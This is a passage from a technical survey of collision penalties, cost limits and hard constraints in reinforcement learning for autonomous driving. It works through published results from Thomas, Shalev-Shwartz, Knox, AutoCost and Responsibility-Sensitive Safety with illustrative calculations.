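In the third row, the penalty only has to cancel the reward the car could collect in the eight steps before the crash, plus a little more because discounting shrinks a penalty that comes later. In the fourth row, a safe but slow drive can lose 1 at every step, so crashing early would stop the losses, and the penalty has to be more than six times as large to prevent this.

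Under these assumptions, only imperfect learners and short-sighted planners need a near-collision cost. An exact optimiser avoids states where a collision is unavoidable, even if the designer assigns a cost only to collisions and never identifies those states.

An earlier penalty can be smaller. If the designer penalises the car when it enters an unavoidable-collision state, H falls to 1 and the one-time penalty for the car in the third row falls from 9 to about 1. More generally, *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) recommends penalising the earlier state when one state where failure is unavoidable leads to another.

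### What makes the penalty grow

Massiani and colleagues also proved, more generally, that some finite penalty is always enough if there is an upper limit on how long an unavoidable failure can take. In theory, a larger penalty does no harm. The penalty they derive grows exponentially with the time to failure divided by the learner's time horizon, so a learner with a short horizon may need a very large penalty for a slow failure.

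One example is a simplified satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. The learner is very short-sighted, with a discount factor γ of 0.6. When the only reward is for reaching the target orbit, any penalty above zero for either failure is enough. When the satellite earns 1 per step for being near the right altitude, regardless of its speed, the penalty has to reach 111, because the satellite also collects this reward on its way to a crash. When it loses reward for moving fast and for using its thruster, the penalty has to reach 136, because these deductions also apply to safe manoeuvres.

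Driving rewards often include a reward for speed and a penalty for delay. A car still receives the speed reward when it can no longer stop in time, and it receives the delay penalty even when it is waiting safely. A designer who adds either term to help the car learn may also have to raise the collision penalty.

Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran (2024), in *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, adjust the reward instead. They keep Thomas and colleagues' bound on the penalty for the violation itself and train a second network to predict failure. As the predicted risk rises, positive rewards shrink and negative ones grow. In seven simulated robot tasks, their method had considerably fewer violations than six others, with similar or better reward. A drawback for driving is that a penalty for harsh braking would almost vanish whenever the predicted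 risk was low.

Large penalties do more harm in practice than in theory. Thomas and colleagues tried several values of C on simulated robots, and larger values led to fewer violations but slower learning. Their proof also covers a learner with an imperfect model of the world, provided it considers a range of possible next states and plans for the worst one. They found that this made the learner too cautious to explore well, so they used the average prediction instead. The guarantee therefore does not apply to the version they tested.

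### When accidents are rare and random

*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) uses the example of a car learning to overtake. A drive without an accident scores between −1 and 1, depending on how well the car overtakes, and a drive with an accident scores −r.

If an accident has probability p and a penalty of r, it lowers the average score by pr. When pr is much smaller than 1, a reckless policy that completes more overtakes can have a better average score than a careful one. To keep the accident probability at or below p, the designer needs to set r far larger than 1/p.

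Such a penalty makes the score extremely noisy. The average squared score is at least pr², and the average score is at most pr + 1 − p in size, so

variance ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)²,

which is roughly pr² when p is small and r is well above 1/p.

If the probability of an accident per drive is at the target of p = 10⁻⁹ and the penalty r for an accident is 10¹⁰, ten times 1/p, accidents lower the average score by 10. This is enough to outweigh any gain from reckless overtaking. But the variance is about 10¹¹, so scores have a standard deviation of about 316,000, while the scores of accident-free drives differ by at most 2. Measuring a policy's average score to within about 1 would take 100 billion drives. After one billion drives, there is a 37% chance that no accident has occurred, and the learner's estimate of the average penalty would then be zero. After one accident the estimate would be 10,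 and after two it would be 20.

Current performance falls far short of this target. At the rate the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found for Waymo, a five-mile drive has about a 6 in a million chance of a crash serious enough to report. Even at that rate, r would have to be far above 160,000.

Assigning a cost to near-collisions can make the signal much less noisy. Suppose one drive in a thousand includes a near-collision and the designer assigns it a cost of 10,000. The average cost per drive is again 10, but the variance falls to about 100,000, a millionth of its earlier value. The learner also gets about a thousand examples from a million drives. This is a good argument for penalizing near-collisions, but only if reducing them also reduces accidents.

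Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead conclude that a learner should not be responsible for preventing accidents, and they leave that to a planner with hard constraints.

### Why the two answers differ by a factor of a billion

Both results follow from one comparison. A penalty deters a risky choice if it exceeds

extra reward from the risk ÷ extra probability of a crash.

Thomas and colleagues compare an action that certainly leads to a crash with one after which a crash can always be avoided, so the difference in crash probability they divide by is 1. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues compare policies whose crash probabilities may differ by only a billionth.

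The size of the penalty needed depends on how well the car can tell dangerous situations from harmless ones, so a rare danger doesn't always require a huge penalty. Suppose a car passes many parked vans, and a child is about to step out from behind one in a million of them. If the car's sensors can see the child, a small penalty is enough to make it slow down for that van. If the van hides the child, the car has to slow down for every van. If each slowdown reduces the reward by 1 unit, the penalty has to exceed a million units.

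A neural network can create the same problem even when the sensors capture everything, because it may treat the two vans alike. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is always enough for a policy represented by a network. The noise problem affects only learners that estimate the average from samples, so r = 10¹⁰ would not be a problem for an exact optimiser with a perfect model.

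Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random dynamics, which shows how hard the problem becomes. They call an action p-safe if the best driving afterwards keeps the probability of a violation below p, and they assume that any other action leads to a violation within H steps with probability at least q. Their formula for the penalty has qγᴴ − p in a denominator. They also note that q cannot exceed p, so this denominator is negative, and no positive penalty satisfies their condition when rewards range from 0 to 1.

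The difficulty is inherent in the problem. With a crash-risk limit of 1%, an action with a 0.99% risk counts as safe and one with a 1.01% risk does not. To make the learner prefer the safe action, the penalty has to be 5,000 times any reward the learner gives up by choosing it, and the required penalty grows without bound as the two risks get closer. A designer can avoid this only if unsafe actions are much riskier than safe ones.

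### The smallest sufficient penalty

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, include this dependence on chance in a formula for the penalty. They consider tasks without discounting that end when the system reaches either a goal or an unsafe state. The reward for entering an unsafe state has to be below

min{r_min, (r_min − r_max) × D/K}.

D, the "diameter", is the largest expected number of steps the task can take, from any state and under any policy that eventually finishes. K, the "controllability", measures how much the choice of policy changes the probability of ending safely. It is 1 when nothing is random and approaches 0 as the policy matters less.

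In the smallest example, the goal is two steps away, an unsafe state is one step away, and each step has a reward of −1. Entering the unsafe state gives a total reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives −2, so the best policy is the unsafe one. Here D is 2 and K is 1, so the formula gives −2. Any reward below −2 for entering the unsafe state makes the longer route to the goal the better policy.

If a car incurs a cost of 1 per second on a drive of up to 20 minutes, the formula gives a penalty of 1,200 when nothing is random. If the choice between two policies changes the probability of a crash by one in a million, K is a millionth and the penalty is 1.2 billion. The formula therefore covers both the small penalties of Thomas and colleagues and the huge ones of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues.

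The formula in *ROSARL* is better read as giving a penalty that is large enough whatever the task rewards are, rather than the smallest one that works. *ROSARL* also states that any smaller penalty makes the best policy unsafe, but this cannot be true of every task. If the safest route is also the quickest, the car needs no penalty.

Nobody could compute D and K for real traffic, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues estimate the penalty during training. The penalty for each violation is the difference between the highest and lowest values in the learner's estimates of future reward. In a grid world with a lava square, fixed penalties that were too small led to policies that entered the lava, and very large ones slowed learning. The estimated penalty balanced safety and learning speed well.

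They also tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without touching hazards. It failed far less often than three established methods, including two that limited the expected cost to zero, but the robot took long detours around every hazard and earned less reward. The method also treats all violations as equally bad, so in the paper's example, breaking a vase counts the same as hitting a baby. A car trained this way would be penalized as much for scraping a bollard as for hitting a pedestrian.

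### What published rewards asked of the driver

Knox and colleagues tested how much safety published reward functions for driving required. Most of the 19 papers they surveyed date from 2017 to 2020, so the results describe older research. They studied ten of the papers in detail, often with help from the original researchers, and could calculate total rewards for nine.

Seven of the nine reward functions give a higher score to a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination than to a car that stays parked. One of the seven was for a racing video game, where real safety standards do not apply. The table shows five of the nine, without discounting.

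| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Complete the drive | Break-even distance per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | None, prefers the crash |
| Town driving, starting from human examples | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 | None, prefers the crash |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 | None, prefers the crash |
| Intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.11 km |
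| Driving among pedestrians | −2,342 | −120 | −31 | 1.02 km |

In the first row, the reward was 1 per metre of progress, and the penalty for maximum damage to a car was 0.00002. That penalty equals the reward for 0.02 mm of progress.

For the two rewards that preferred parking to crashing, Knox and colleagues calculated an *indifference point*. This is the success rate s at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked:

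parked = s × completed drive + (1 − s) × crash.

For the intersection, −1 = 0.8s − 10.1(1 − s), so the break-even success rate s is 0.835. Any policy that crashes on fewer than about one drive in six scores above −1. At that crash rate, the car completes 5.06 drives per crash, plus half of the drive that ends in the crash. Each drive is about 20 m, so the car covers 0.11 km per crash.

The figure for driving among pedestrians is 1.02 km. The paper's appendix prints a crash score of −515.71 for this reward, but the reward's formula gives about −2,342, which matches the published result. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated a drunk teenager's crash rate by multiplying the American rate for drivers aged 16 and 17 by 37. Under even the strictest of the nine rewards, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager would still be acceptable.

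The comparison is rough, because the human figures include only crashes reported to the police. It also covers only the choice between continuing and giving up the drive. A car can still learn to brake from a reward that scores a crash above staying parked. In the CARLA example, crashing halfway scores 501 and finishing scores 1,003, so the car scores more if it can avoid the crash and continue. But the same reward can keep the car driving when it should give up, for example in fog so thick that a crash is likely.

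The indifference point also gives the penalty needed for a chosen level of safety. If a car receives a reward of 1 per metre driven and nothing while parked, driving and parking score equally when the penalty equals the average distance between crashes in metres. Matching the drunk teenager's crash rate requires a penalty of about 2 million, and matching Waymo's rate of reported crashes requires about 1.3 billion. Penalties this large bring back the noise that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warned about.

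Knox and colleagues discuss a similar objection. Under a realistic collision penalty, a policy that still drives badly may correctly learn not to drive, and so never improve. They suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy gets better, or starting from a policy that already drives fairly well. In both cases the final reward still describes what the designer wants.

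The eight groups of researchers who explained how they chose their rewards do not seem to have worked this way. They all adjusted the weights by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. That can produce a decent policy for one simulator and one learning method, but the resulting penalty is a poor measure of how bad a crash is. Only one of the ten papers studied in detail fully specified its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a drive, so readers could not easily check the others.

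Knox and colleagues propose measuring every outcome in money instead. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, a nine-second delay costs 5 cents, so slowing down for that delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a death by more than about four in a billion. This makes the size of the penalty defensible, but it requires a car to estimate risks far smaller than its forecasts can distinguish.

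### Newer rewards

Nobody appears to have repeated the indifference-point survey on rewards published since 2025. Recent reviews mainly list what rewards contain. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) reports that the safety term is still commonly a single penalty at collision, and that only a few studies use penalties based on near misses, time to collision or headway. It also reports that most weights come from expert judgement. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) cites Knox and colleagues' warning about risk tolerance and finds that most driving rewards still add all their terms into one number, which loses the order of priorities.

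*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* lists penalties for entering a buffer around a pedestrian and small bonuses for every step without a collision. A parked car also collects this bonus, so adding the bonus makes a reward look more cautious in Knox and colleagues' test. Thomas and colleagues removed a similar bonus from their robot tasks because it was an implicit safety goal within the ordinary reward.

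Designers could run such checks before training. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) proposes writing the reward as a formal model that a program can verify in advance. It attributes faulty behaviour involving the collision penalty to engineers' poor understanding of the rewards they design.

The indifference point depends only on the rewards for reaching the goal, crashing and staying parked. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, for example, uses a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.75 for a collision. If a collision ends the drive and a parked car scores zero, this reward passes the first test, because parking scores higher than crashing. But the break-even success rate is 0.75/1.75, or 43%, so a car that crashed on more than half its drives could still outscore a parked one. A policy trained on this reward can be much safer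 than that, because in most situations avoiding a crash gives up little reward and is the only way to reach the goal.

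## Limits on expected total cost

In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the designer sets a limit on the expected total cost, and the training method determines the penalty per unit of cost. The designer doesn't have to guess a collision penalty in advance, but does need to know what the limit allows. The trained policy may also exceed the limit.

### How training enforces a limit

The *Lagrangian method* combines reward and cost into one score,

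reward − λ × (cost − d),

where reward and cost are expected totals per drive and d is the limit. The multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost, measured in reward. While the policy changes to raise the score, λ rises whenever the cost is above the limit and falls, though never below zero, whenever the cost is under it.

Suppose a car can cross a junction carefully or fast. Careful driving earns a reward of 10 and crashes on 0.05% of drives, while fast driving earns 12 and crashes on 1%. A crash has a cost of 1, and the limit on expected cost is 0.001, or one crash in a thousand drives. Fast driving scores higher until λ reaches the extra reward divided by the extra crash probability, 2/0.0095, or about 211.

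If each update moves λ by 1,000 times the gap between cost and limit, λ rises by 9 per update while the car drives fast, and passes 211 after 24 updates. The car then switches to careful driving, which keeps the cost under the limit, so λ falls by 0.5 per update until fast driving scores higher again. In the long run the car drives fast in one update out of 19, and its average crash rate is exactly one in a thousand. But the engineer keeps only one policy at the end of training, and that policy could be the one that drives fast.

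Real learners change their policies gradually, which makes these swings smaller, but *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Harmonic Gradient for Safe and Efficient Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) still describes large oscillations as a weakness of the method. Sampling makes the oscillations worse. If the true crash rate is one in a thousand and each update uses 100 drives, about 90% of updates will include no crashes, and the rest will have a measured crash rate at least ten times the limit.

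*Constrained policy optimisation* (CPO) restricts each update instead. It looks for the policy with the best predicted reward that differs only slightly from the present one and satisfies

present cost + predicted change in cost ≤ d.

If the current cost is 0.08 and the limit is 0.1, an update may raise the cost by at most 0.02. If the current cost is 0.15, the update has to lower it by at least 0.05. When no small change can do that, CPO ignores the reward and only reduces the cost. CPO's predictions come from sampled drives and are accurate only for small changes, so the policy can still end up over the limit.

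### What a limit permits

If a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the drive, a limit of 0.1 on expected total cost allows 10% of drives to crash. Discounting loosens the limit further. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps per second, a crash ten seconds into the drive counts as only 0.37, so the same limit allows 27% of drives to crash at that point.

If every near-collision step also has a cost of 0.1, one second of driving too close counts as much as a crash. Without discounting, all three policies in this table exactly meet a limit of 0.1.

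| Crashes per 100 drives | Near-collision steps per drive | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Training will favour whichever of the three earns the most reward. A designer who considers them unequal can set separate limits for collisions and near-collisions, as *BAP-SRL* does, but will then have more multipliers to tune.

A limit on expected total cost can be hard to interpret. In *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared several learning methods at simulated junctions without traffic lights. For the methods that use a cost, a collision or leaving the road has a cost of 5. The cost for closeness is zero beyond 3 m and rises to 1 per step at 1 m. The limit is 0.2, which would allow a crash in 4% of drives if crashes were the only cost. But a single step at 2 m adds 0.5,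 more than twice the limit, and one second at 1 m adds twice as much as a collision.

The Lagrangian learner in this comparison ended 12.4% of its drives in a collision or a breach of the traffic rules. If each of these had a cost of 5, they alone would add about 0.6 per drive before discounting, three times the limit. In a test with denser traffic than in training, the share rose to 23.1%. A policy that meets its limit in training may still exceed it in a different mix of traffic.

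The learner also applied its limit to the estimated future cost averaged over stored moments from many drives, rather than to the expected cost at the start of each drive. Some of those moments came just before a crash, when discounting hardly reduces the collision cost. If all drives last ten seconds, a collision costs 1 and the limit is 0.1, this version would allow about 16% of drives to end in a crash, compared with 27% under the usual definition. The same limit reported in two papers can therefore allow different crash rates.

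### Averages, probabilities, tails and single states

A limit on average cost does not determine how the cost is spread over drives. Suppose policy A enters one near-collision state in every drive, with a cost of 0.1, while policy B has no cost in 99% of drives and a cost of 10 in the remaining 1%. Both average 0.1 per drive. The table compares them under four kinds of limit.

| Limit | Policy A | Policy B |
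|---|---|---|
| Average cost of at most 0.1 | 0.1, passes | 0.1, passes |
| At most 0.5% of drives with a cost of 1 or more | 0%, passes | 1%, fails |
| Average cost of at most 1 in the worst 5% of drives | 0.1, passes | 2, fails |
| No cost in any state | Fails | Fails |

The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst share of outcomes. It makes a real difference only when costs vary in size. Suppose the only cost is 1 for a crash, which ends the drive. A 1% crash rate then gives an average cost of 0.2 over the worst 5% of drives. Limiting that average to 0.1 is the same as limiting the crash rate to 0.5%, which the designer could do directly.

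Li, Yu and colleagues apply this measure to reward instead of cost. Their learner maximises the average of the worst quarter of outcomes. Without the filter that normally corrects its actions, it ended 10.1% of drives in a violation and almost never got stuck. The Lagrangian learner ended 12.4% of drives in a violation and got stuck in 13.1%. Focusing on a smaller share of bad outcomes generally reduced violations, but when the share was very small, the car treated ordinary situations as dangerous and froze.

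The strictest option is a limit that applies in every state. In theory, a zero limit on the average cost already does this, because costs that are never negative can average zero only if they are zero everywhere the policy goes, as both Zhang and colleagues and *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) point out. With any limit above zero, the two requirements differ, because low costs in safe states can offset high costs in dangerous ones.

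Feasible Actor-Critic gives each state its own multiplier. In Li, Yu and colleagues' comparison, it had violations in 13.6% of drives, slightly more than the ordinary Lagrangian method, and got stuck more often, in 22.1%. Applying a rule to every state is also a problem when a collision is unavoidable, because no action can lower the expected cost and the multiplier keeps rising without any benefit.

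*CIMRL* (Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues, 2024) describes a different state-by-state check, developed at the delivery-robot company Nuro. A network trained on human driving proposes several paths, a second network estimates the future risk of each, and the car chooses only among paths below a risk threshold. If no path qualifies, the car follows a separate policy meant to reduce the risk. On recorded Waymo scenes, the car collided in 16.8% of tests, compared with 41% to 43% when it just followed the proposed paths. But an ordinary learner without the check collided in 18.0%, so the check may have contributed little.

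### AutoCost: a cost beside the forbidden area

He and colleagues ran the clearest test of whether an early cost helps a learner keep to a limit. They used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, rather than a driving test. The robot must reach a goal, or push a box there, without entering marked hazard areas or hitting pillars. The original cost is positive only when the robot breaks one of these rules.

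PPO-Lagrangian adds a multiplier to PPO, a common learning method that changes the policy in small steps. In robot training with a cost limit of 0.5, both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian brought the average cost down to about 0.5. With a limit of zero, robots trained with either method kept committing violations even after training had settled.

This is surprising for PPO-Lagrangian, because the multiplier can never fall under a zero limit. Again, the likely cause is that hardly any of the sampled experience contains a violation. The researchers tried several remedies, with the following results.

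| Cost and limit | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Original cost, limit of 0 | Violations continue | Violations continue |
| Original cost, limit of −1 | No violations, much less reward | Violations continue |
| Cost for every step towards a hazard | No violations, poor reward | Almost no violations, good reward |
| Original cost plus a searched cost, limit of 0 | No violations, somewhat less reward | No violations, somewhat less reward |
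| Searched cost alone, limit of 0 | Few violations | Few violations |

No policy can have a negative total cost, so CPO always exceeds a limit of −1. It therefore only reduces cost, which explains the lost reward. PPO-Lagrangian behaved about the same as it had with a limit of zero.

At each step, the cost is the distance by which the robot has moved closer to the nearest hazard, or zero if it has moved away. It does not depend on how far away the hazard still is. If the car in the running example drove from 100 m to 5 m behind a stopped vehicle, it would incur a total cost of 95 at any speed, nearly all of it while the car was in no danger. This helps explain why CPO, which is designed to satisfy the limit at every update, became too cautious to do its task. He and colleagues also tried other hand-written costs, but none gave both zero violations and good reward.

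They then had a program search for a cost. Each candidate was a tiny neural network with 41 adjustable numbers, which received only the robot's readings of nearby hazards and produced an extra cost to add to the original one. The search worked as follows:

1. Generate 50 random candidates.
2. Train one robot with CPO and another with PPO-Lagrangian on each candidate, with a limit of zero.
3. Rank the candidates by how often the trained robots broke the original rules, and keep the best 10%. If more than 10% led to no violations, keep those with the most reward.
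4. Make a new set of candidates by randomly altering the survivors, and repeat.

No candidate cost function eliminated violations in the first round, but many did by the seventh. The researchers chose the one with the highest reward and mapped its values around a hazard. The values were positive in a band just outside the hazard's edge, so the search had produced a cost for near-violations even though no one had asked for one.

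The search used only one task, in which a simple robot had to reach a goal among hazard areas. The researchers then reused the cost unchanged with pillars, the box-pushing task and a wheeled robot. In all of these, both methods reached zero violations only with the extra cost. Reward fell somewhat because the robots kept further from the hazards.

The exception was a four-legged robot, with which PPO-Lagrangian reached zero violations but CPO did not. CPO also failed to earn any meaningful reward with this robot, with or without the extra cost, so its violations are more a sign of trouble learning the task than of a problem with the cost.

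The limit required a combined cost of zero, but neither method achieved this. The robots kept straying into the band around the hazards but stopped entering the hazards themselves. The extra cost had moved the forbidden area outwards, so the learners' remaining violations of the limit were harmless.

A designer could get a similar effect by manually widening the area where the cost applies. He et al. tried this with PPO-Lagrangian, using margin factors of 1.25, 1.5, 1.75 and 3. Only the widest margin eliminated violations, and it earned much less reward than the searched cost. The size and shape of the margin clearly matter. But part of the searched cost's advantage comes from selection, because the search tried hundreds of candidates and favoured those with high reward, while the researchers tried only four margins.

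The searched cost alone led to far fewer violations than the original cost alone, but some remained. The researchers suggest that they remained because the search had always included the original cost. A designer who adds a near-collision cost should therefore keep the collision cost too.

These results are good evidence that a charge just outside a forbidden area can help when training doesn't eliminate all violations. They apply only partly to driving, because a hazard area in Safety Gym doesn't move, so a fixed band around it is always in the right place. Around a moving car, the band would have to change with both vehicles' speeds, and another driver's actions could put the self-driving car inside it.

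### Constraints in driving simulators

The nearest equivalent for cars is the method in *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which uses two constraints, each with its own multiplier. The long-term constraint limits the expected total cost, to which each collision or lane departure adds 1. The short-term constraint requires the next five states to meet rules on time to collision, speed and heading. A network is trained to classify whether a stretch of driving meets those rules.

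Training used 20 random road maps in the MetaDrive simulator, and testing used 20 new ones. TRPO, which appears in the table, is similar to PPO but limits the size of each policy update more strictly.

| Method | Reached the destination | Average cost per drive |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 71% | 15.25 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 63% | 2.56 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 27% | 1.57 |
| Feasible Actor-Critic | 68% | 3.29 |
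| Long- and short-term constraints | 91% | 1.31 |

The new method builds on PPO, so comparing it with PPO-Lagrangian nearly isolates the effect of the short-term constraint. The new method had roughly half the cost of PPO-Lagrangian and got far more cars to their destination. TRPO-Lagrangian's cost was also low, differing from the new method's by only 0.26, well within the variation between groups of tests, but it rarely finished a drive.

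In separate tests at intersections, the car with both constraints reached its destination every time, yet its average cost was 0.64 per drive. A car in this simulator can evidently hit something and carry on, so a 100% success rate doesn't mean the drives were safe. A rival method, Exact Penalty Optimization, had lower costs at intersections (0.46) and roundabouts (0.60 against 0.88), though it finished fewer drives. Hu and colleagues attribute their method's extra collisions to its caution, saying that other vehicles ran into the car while it waited to give way.

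A policy can also receive information about approaching danger without being penalized for it. In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) trained a network to predict how many steps remain until the next violation, up to 60 steps ahead, and gave the policy this prediction along with its sensor readings. The cost stays at 2 for a collision or for leaving the road, and zero otherwise. This fits Knox and colleagues' rule about measuring outcomes, since being near danger adds no cost by itself.

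They added the prediction to five constrained learning methods and tested each method on 1,000 scenes from each of two collections of recorded real drives, Waymo and nuPlan. Each table cell shows the result without the prediction, then with it.

| Method | Cost, Waymo | Success, Waymo | Cost, nuPlan | Success, nuPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 → 1.52 | 88% → 82% | 3.26 → 1.33 | 79% → 78% |
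| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 → 1.54 | 81% → 90% | 1.57 → 1.15 | 72% → 66% |
| TRPO with a PID controller | 1.15 → 1.22 | 67% → 92% | 2.49 → 5.17 | 52% → 71% |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 → 1.60 | 82% → 83% | 1.56 → 3.52 | 92% → 74% |
| P3O | 1.96 → 1.25 | 89% → 93% | 3.24 → 2.75 | 78% → 85% |

On the Waymo scenes, cost fell for four of the five methods. On nuPlan, it fell for three and more than doubled for the other two. Only P3O improved on every measure. The paper reports many of these differences as statistically significant, but its tests account only for variation between scenes. Training again from a different random start might change the results for every scene at once. Replaying the human drivers' paths gave costs of 0.16 and 0.07, so even the better policies were far from human performance.

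The prediction helped more clearly when the researchers added random noise to the distance sensor. The cost of plain CPO rose from about 2 to over 10 at fairly low noise levels, while the cost of CPO with the prediction stayed below 3.

*Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) varies the cost limit between 0 and 0.1 according to the traffic density and the user's appetite for risk. The cost includes predicted collisions and failures to merge as well as real collisions, so a limit of 0.06 does not mean a 6% chance of a crash. Letting a passenger choose the limit is also questionable, because other people on the road share the risk.

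In heavy traffic, the method with a cost limit had an average cost of 0.02 and a collision rate of 0.3%, compared with 0.44 and 1.0% for a similar learner without constraints. In light traffic, the cost fell from 0.10 to 0.02, but the collision rate stayed at 0.5%. The method also replaces actions that seem likely to cause a collision, so the improvement can't be attributed to the cost limit alone. Unconstrained PPO did just as well in heavy traffic, with a cost of 0.01 and a collision rate of 0.3%, though it crashed more often in medium traffic (1.8% against 0.5%).

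Zhang and colleagues set the limit to zero, but no policy could meet it, even on an empty road. Their cost includes a term that shrinks with distance from the edge of the driving area but never reaches zero. A similar term applies to any vehicle up to 50 m ahead in the lane. At 15 m/s, this second term is 0.0002 at a gap of 40 m, 0.05 at 20 m, 0.65 at 10 m and 3.7 at 2 m. A collision adds another 100.

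In practice, the training procedure keeps the multiplier fixed at 1, so the cost acts as an ordinary penalty and nothing enforces the limit. The method combines the two goals in a new way. When a change would improve the reward but also raise the cost, the method searches for a nearby change that improves both as far as possible.

The trained car had no collisions in 50 simulated scenarios covering 600 km. The researchers compared it only with a version that had no separate safety constraint, and that version collided more often throughout training. Driving 600 km without a collision is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as one collision every 200 km.

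## Hard constraints and how they differ from costs

Zhang and colleagues' policy treats danger as a penalty, so a large enough reward can outweigh it. Under a hard constraint, the planner rejects every plan that breaks a rule, however high its reward. How much protection this gives depends on the rule and on the information the planner has when applying it.

### The difference in one sum

Suppose a car has a target speed of 15 m/s on a road where it must not exceed 10 m/s. The planner picks the speed v that minimises (v − 15)² subject to v ≤ 10, which gives v = 10 m/s.

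The designer could replace the constraint with a penalty for the excess, v − 10, whenever it is positive. A linear penalty is a weight times the excess, and a quadratic penalty is a weight times the excess squared. The table shows the speed the planner then chooses, in m/s.

| Weight | Linear penalty | Quadratic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 13 | 11 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.45 |
| 100 | 10 | 10.05 |

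At the 10 m/s limit, going slightly faster improves the original score at a rate of 10 per m/s. A linear penalty applies its full rate as soon as the speed exceeds the limit, so a weight of 10 or more cancels the gain. A quadratic penalty's rate starts at zero and grows with the excess, so a small enough excess still improves the total score, whatever the weight.

A penalty is *exact* if it gives the same answer as the constraint. In a convex problem, where any locally best solution is also the best overall, a linear penalty is exact once its weight exceeds the constraint's *Lagrange multiplier*. The multiplier is the rate at which the score would improve if the designer loosened the limit, and in this example it is 10. Choosing whether to pass an obstacle on the left or the right is not a convex problem, so the result holds only near one solution.

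The right weight depends on the situation. If the car's target speed is 25 m/s, the multiplier rises to 30, and a penalty with a weight of 10 lets the car drive at 20 m/s. The constraint limits the car to 10 m/s in both cases without adjustment.

The result also requires that a feasible solution exists, usually one that satisfies the constraints with some margin. If the car cannot slow below 12 m/s in time, the constrained problem has no solution, while the linear penalty with a weight of 10 still gives 12 m/s.

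Many planners soften their constraints. The planner in *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* uses *slack variables*, which let a plan violate a collision constraint for a penalty, so that the solver always returns a plan. Additional slack variables define a zone around each vehicle that the car enters only if necessary. The penalty for entering this zone is a near-collision cost, although the planner appears to have only hard constraints.

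### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A constraint that forbids only collisions can't help once the car is unable to stop in time, so a useful constraint has to restrict the car while it can still avoid the collision.

The best-known rule of this kind comes from Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They worked at Mobileye, which makes driving systems, and wanted a rule they could prove safe. It would take about 30 billion miles of test driving to show that a car has at most one fatal accident per billion hours, and engineers would have to repeat the driving after every change to the planning software.

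*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* argues that no rule can promise absolute safety. If the vehicles surrounding a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway close in, nothing the car does will prevent a crash, and it can avoid ever being in that position only by staying parked. The paper's model, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), therefore has a narrower aim. It requires that the car never cause an accident and that it make up for reasonable mistakes by others.

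The simplest part of RSS formalises the rule against hitting someone from behind. It assumes that the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it reasonably might, and that the car behind keeps accelerating until it responds. The safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, ρ is the response time and a is the most the rear car may accelerate during it. The rear car then brakes at b or harder, and the front vehicle brakes at B at most.

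The table uses a response time of 0.8 s, the highway value from *SafeCast* (2025), a traffic forecasting system. The other values, a = 2, b = 6 and B = 8 m/s², are illustrative.

| Situation | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| Both vehicles at 15 m/s | 21.5 m |
| Both vehicles at 30 m/s | 51.6 m |
| Car at 15 m/s, stopped vehicle ahead | 35.6 m |
| Both at 15 m/s, leader might brake at 10 m/s² | 24.4 m |
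| Both at 15 m/s, follower on packed snow (b = 2.9), leader on a dry patch | 46.1 m |

RSS defines a situation as dangerous when the gap falls below the safe distance, and it then requires a *proper response*. During the response time, the rear car may accelerate at no more than a. After that, it must brake at b or harder until it has stopped or the distance is safe again. The only requirement for the front car is that it not brake harder than B.

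Two vehicles can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so RSS has a similar formula for the sideways gap. The proper response applies to whichever gap became unsafe last, so a car that drifts towards its neighbour must stop drifting, and a car that catches up with the one ahead must brake.

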